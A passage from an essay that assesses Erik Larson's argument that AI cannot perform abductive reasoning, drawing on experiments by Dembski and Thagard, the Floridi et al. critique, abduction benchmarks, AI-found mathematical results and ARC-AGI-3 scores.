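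Larson defends human judgment using the Linda problem, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. When asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% to 90% of undergraduates at major universities chose the second answer. That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Larson replies that the students were reading a story, not doing a calculation. People expect a speaker to mention details for a reason, so the students looked for the answer that made the details matter.

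This is a fair defense, but it could also excuse ChatGPT. Larson calls it confabulation when a model makes the assumption that two events in one passage must be connected, though he calls the same assumption good sense in students. Both the model and the students are treating the details as if somebody had put them there for a reason.

Larson also changes what he means by a small world. Poker is one because its rules are known and one hand is best. Neither is true of writing an essay or comforting a friend, both of which LLMs attempt. Larson can still call language a small world because more data helps, but more experience also helps doctors and detectives, and he would surely say they work in the large world.

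The post's main practical example is self-driving cars, which Larson says have been "stuck at a stop light since roughly 2016." When he wrote this, Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. He could answer that Waymo operates only in areas it has mapped in detail, which limits what its cars have to handle. Even so, a city street with pedestrians and other drivers is much more open-ended than a poker game.

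### Current events and business

In 2023, Larson complained that the version of ChatGPT then available had no information from after January 2022, which made it "basically blind" to anything later and of "almost zero value" for reasoning about the present. He said updating it would mean running 3,125 servers for more than three months and would cost a couple of billion dollars.

He qualified this after the talk, when he told Horgan that Microsoft had connected ChatGPT to its search engine, Bing, so one could argue that it did know about current events, "although it's basically writing summaries of webpages." Many chatbots can now search the web, which lets them use today's news without retraining. Larson had compared this sort of patch to plugging a leak, and it did give models access to current events. Search does less to prevent hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in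 which it reduced errors, but they note that a model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

Larson also said that ChatGPT was "not causing a major splash in the business world," and he suspected that its unreliability was the reason. He was right that few businesses had adopted it, since only 3.7% of firms in the US Census Bureau's regular survey reported using AI of any kind that fall. By August 2025 the figure had risen to 9.7%, still a small minority. His explanation is harder to judge, because ChatGPT had been available for only ten months when he gave the talk, and companies are often slow to adopt new software even when it works.

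## Whether language models perform abduction

William Dembski, who praised *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* when it came out, used to think that inference to the best explanation was "forever beyond the reach of artificial intelligence." He changed his mind over two days in September 2023, as he recounts in *Inferring the Best Explanation via Artificial Intelligence* (2023). On the first day he asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two explanations, and it did this well. Colleagues objected that somebody else had already done the hard part by supplying the explanations, and that choosing between them took only ordinary probability. So the next day he gave GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard a story without an explanation.

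### The pianist and the gun

Dembski asked the chatbots to make sense of a story. Fred, a concert pianist, likes to play boogie-woogie at his friend Joe's honky-tonk in West Virginia. One night he suddenly has to stop and can't start again. Joe puts a gun to Fred's temple. Fred is taken aback for a moment, then thanks Joe and goes back to playing, and nobody in the room finds this strange.

GPT-4 first listed what needed explaining, such as why Fred stopped and why he was grateful. It then suggested that Fred had a rare medical condition that made him freeze while playing, and that only a fright could snap him out of it. In this account, nobody panicked because Joe and the regulars knew about the condition. Dembski then suggested "hiccups" and asked whether that was a better explanation. GPT-4 agreed that it was, because scaring people is a common folk remedy for hiccups that most readers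 would know.

Bard's answers were much worse. The first were that Joe was protecting Fred from a rowdy crowd, or giving him permission to express himself. After the hint, Bard's answer correctly identified that Joe wanted to cure the hiccups, but still treated it as unclear why he thought a gun would help. When Dembski tried again five weeks later, Bard's answer was that the hiccups were a metaphor for Fred's creativity.

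GPT-4's answers were enough for Dembski. In the corrected wording of Mind Matters' *Inferring the Best Explanation Using Artificial Intelligence*, he found it hard to deny that such inferences "are within ChatGPT's ability." (His own blog has "beyond," an obvious slip.)

This was only one story, and it closely resembles an old riddle in which a man asks a bartender for a glass of water, the bartender points a gun at him, and the man says thank you and leaves, because the fright cured his hiccups. The riddle very likely appeared many times in GPT-4's training data. The hint also gave away the answer, so the second reply shows only that GPT-4 could explain why the answer fit.

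The first reply is better evidence. GPT-4 came up with both an ailment and a cure by fright, though nobody had mentioned either. If it had been reciting the riddle, the word "hiccups" would have appeared in this reply. Dembski undersells the reply when he says that it failed to explain why the crowd stayed calm, because it included the explanation that the regulars knew about Fred's condition.

Bard failed, and Dembski says that if he had seen only its answers, he would still have considered AI incapable of such inferences. He would have mistaken one product's weakness for a limit of the whole method, since both chatbots ran on models trained to predict text.

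### Thagard's tests

Paul Thagard, a philosopher who has spent more than 40 years building computer models of thinking, was also pessimistic in 2021. In a book published that year, he rated the leading AI systems poorly and wrote that closing the gaps would probably take centuries. "I have never been so wrong so fast," he writes in *AI Boom or Doom?* (2026), the draft of a forthcoming book.

In *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?* (2024), Thagard proposed benchmarks for both halves of abduction, creating hypotheses and evaluating them. He found that ChatGPT could do both in many domains, though it was limited to words and pictures.

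The draft also describes tests that respond to particular critics. The linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues had argued that systems like ChatGPT can describe and predict how an apple falls but cannot explain it, because explanation requires knowing what would happen if things were different. Thagard asked GPT-4 what the apple would do without gravity, and it correctly answered that the apple would not fall.

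The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues had tested LaMDA, an older Google model, on a task that small children can do, and it failed. The children watch which objects set off a machine and work out which ones are "blickets," ignoring misleading shapes and colors. When Thagard gave ChatGPT the task, he replaced "blicket" with "gooble" so that it could not just look up the answer in published papers, and ChatGPT solved the problem instantly.

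These tests are weaker than Thagard suggests. Falling apples appear in many physics lessons, and changing one word does not disguise a famous experiment. When Thagard asked ChatGPT how it had identified the gooble, it described forming hypotheses about what might set off the machine. He treats this as evidence of causal reasoning, but ChatGPT could have produced that description without reasoning that way. Larson had complained in 2023 that ChatGPT makes up explanations for its answers.

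### Output or process

Dembski's post includes a comment from a colleague who wondered whether GPT-4 finds explanations in a completely different way from people. An ideal statistical reasoner would have every possible hypothesis in mind already and would rank them by Bayes' rule:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is considered, and P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying them ranks the hypotheses in light of the evidence. A freezing disease and a case of hiccups would both explain Fred's gratitude, but hiccups are far more common, so they rank higher. The colleague suggested that GPT-4 comes closer to this ideal than people do because it has so many hypotheses available. It might resemble a chess computer, which beats people by brute force. Dembski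 added that people may deserve more credit, since they reach good explanations with far less information.

He has a point about credit, but the chess comparison is loose. A chess program examines millions of positions before it moves, while GPT-4 wrote its answer one token at a time without a comparable search. Its advantage was the amount of text it had learned from. Bayes' rule also doesn't explain where hypotheses come from, which was the part Larson thought nobody could program.

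In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), Floridi, Morley and colleagues make a fuller case that the process matters. They argue that LLMs are fundamentally statistical and only appear to perform abduction. The model predicts the word "fire" where a person who sees smoke would infer that there is a fire. A model trained on the enormous number of explanations people have written learns how explanations usually go. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, it may suggest a weak battery, mention thick engine oil as an alternative and conclude that the battery is more likely. The answer sounds like a mechanic's because the model has learned from explanations like the ones mechanics write.

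The most serious objection they consider is that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests. They reply that a model may have been trained on many similar problems, like a student who has studied so many worked solutions that new problems look familiar. If the format changes, people can adapt but the model may fail. This is a good reply because it can be tested by giving models problems in unfamiliar formats.

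Floridi and colleagues give a less satisfactory answer about models that reason at length before replying. They say that these models are still completing text, because the reasoning is also text. They add that if developers someday built in an "abduction engine," it would only confirm that today's models lack one. No performance could count against this position, because they deny that success by predicting text is abduction and would take success by any other means as confirmation. Larson's argument about Wide AI has the same problem.

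They also infer too much from the fact that a model predicts the next token. That describes the model's training task and its output, but not the computation that produces the output. The small Othello network was only predicting moves, and it did so by using a model of the board. Nobody has shown that a chatbot does anything comparable when it explains a story, but predicting tokens doesn't rule it out.

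Even Peirce's followers disagree about whether language models perform abduction. In a December 2024 discussion on a mailing list devoted to his work, the Danish scholar Frederik Stjernfelt had "no doubt" that deep learning uses abduction. He thought this explained why language models make so many errors, since abduction is guesswork. In his view, their real problem was that they could neither identify which of their claims were guesses nor test them. Another member, Mike Bergman, thought abduction was missing because the models did not generate new hypotheses. A third member thought AI had been generating hypotheses for some time, but not in the way people do.

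Larson has little reason to insist that a machine use a particular process, since he accepted Turing's test and kept theories of the mind out of his book. A machine that reliably came up with good explanations, however it worked, would answer his claim that nobody knew how to program abduction.

### Choosing or inventing

Dembski's colleagues had objected that choosing between ready-made explanations is not enough. In 2019, *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, by Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, introduced a test of such choices based on very short stories. For example, Jenny comes home to find her house in a mess and remembers that she left a window open. The most plausible explanation is that a thief broke in. The best model at the time chose the better explanation in 68.9% of cases, and people did so in 91.4%.

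*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent language models, none a current flagship, on 50 of these stories. The four larger models chose correctly between 88% and 94% of the time, about as often as people had in 2019. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a commercial system called Jev, which returns a choice without writing any text, scored 86.7%. On long detective stories, Jev scored only 36.0%, while the best language model scored 73.3%. Choosing between two short explanations is evidently much easier than weighing many clues, and language models have become fairly good at both.

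Language models are worse at coming up with explanations. When models had to write their own for the short stories, the average score fell from 84.5% to 38.2%. On e-CARE, a collection of questions about causes and effects, it fell from 82.8% to 47.5%.

Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Random guessing gets half of all two-way choices right, so a model that could answer 69% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 84.5%. Another language model also graded the written explanations against a reference answer, so an explanation that a raccoon made Jenny's mess could be marked wrong, even though a raccoon can come through an open window too. But the gap between 69% and 38.2% is still large, and it supports the suspicion that machines can rank explanations more easily than they can invent them.

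Longer reasoning does not reliably close this gap. Salimi and colleagues found that having models write out their steps helped when the explanation followed from a chain of premises. On one such task, the score of a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, rose from 13.3% to 68.0%. But writing out the steps often made open-ended guesses worse. On one task of that kind, the score of a larger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, fell from 76.7% to 64.7%. These results fit Larson's view that deduction and abduction are different skills, but not his view that machines can't have both.

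Researchers have also begun to train models directly for abduction. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reaching the right explanation, covering the evidence, and reasoning from the evidence to the explanation rather than the reverse. The reward for direction may not help much. When Salimi and colleagues scored the direction of models' written reasoning from 0 to 1, correct answers averaged 0.70 and wrong ones 0.69. Scores for covering the evidence differed more, averaging 0.72 for correct answers and 0.61 for wrong ones.

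All these tests have answers that somebody already knew, so they cannot show whether a model can produce an idea that is new to everyone. Mathematics can, because a new proof can be checked. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of simple conditions. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of values. "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method with no human input. OpenAI's AI produced its own refutation, and a computer has checked the proof.

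This is not a standard case of abduction, because the task was not to explain a surprising observation, and proving that an algorithm works is deduction. But an algorithm has to be thought of before it can be proved to work, and no person thought of this one.

The result also weakens Larson's argument from Copernicus, that a learning system would only have refined the accepted model. Many results in the field assumed that the hypothesis was true, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). Claude had presumably learned from many papers that made this assumption, but it still found that the hypothesis was false.

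Brute force does not seem to be a good general explanation of such discoveries either. In another case, people using the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing conjecture in algebra. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

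### Testing a guess

Anyone who guesses at an explanation has to keep checking it against new evidence, as Larson said of the wet street. Salimi and colleagues tested this with 50 cases in which a model had to name the group behind malicious online activity. The evidence arrived in four to six batches, and the model answered after each one.

In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. The models often kept a wrong answer, since even the best one finished with only 44% correct. A model started with a wrong answer and ended with the right one in just seven runs. However, Salimi and colleagues ran each case only once. They also switched off the models' built-in reasoning for this test, or set it to the minimum where they could not switch it off, so the results may understate what the same models can do with more reasoning.

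Stronger models have done much better than earlier ones on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzles that Larson preferred because nobody could pass them from memory. The player enters a small game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. This is close to abduction as Peirce described it, because a move has a surprising result, the player guesses a rule that would explain it, and the next move tests the guess. When the test launched, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026) that people could solve every game and that leading models scored below 1%.

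By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, and Mowshowitz's "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (November 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The standard scores are the fairer comparison with March, and they are still an enormous improvement. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that models can handle only familiar problems. Larson could reply that the format was no longer new to the developers by November, since they had had eight months to prepare for it. Each game also has fixed rules and responds to every move, which makes it a small world in his sense.

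The models look weaker at research, which is more open-ended. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would, but no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

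The weaker models also stuck with their first attempts in the cyberattack cases, so this behavior probably doesn't result only from switching off reasoning. In a game, a wrong guess about the rules soon leads to a move that doesn't work, and a proof checker rejects a faulty proof. A poor idea in a research report produces no such signal, so the model has to detect the problem itself.
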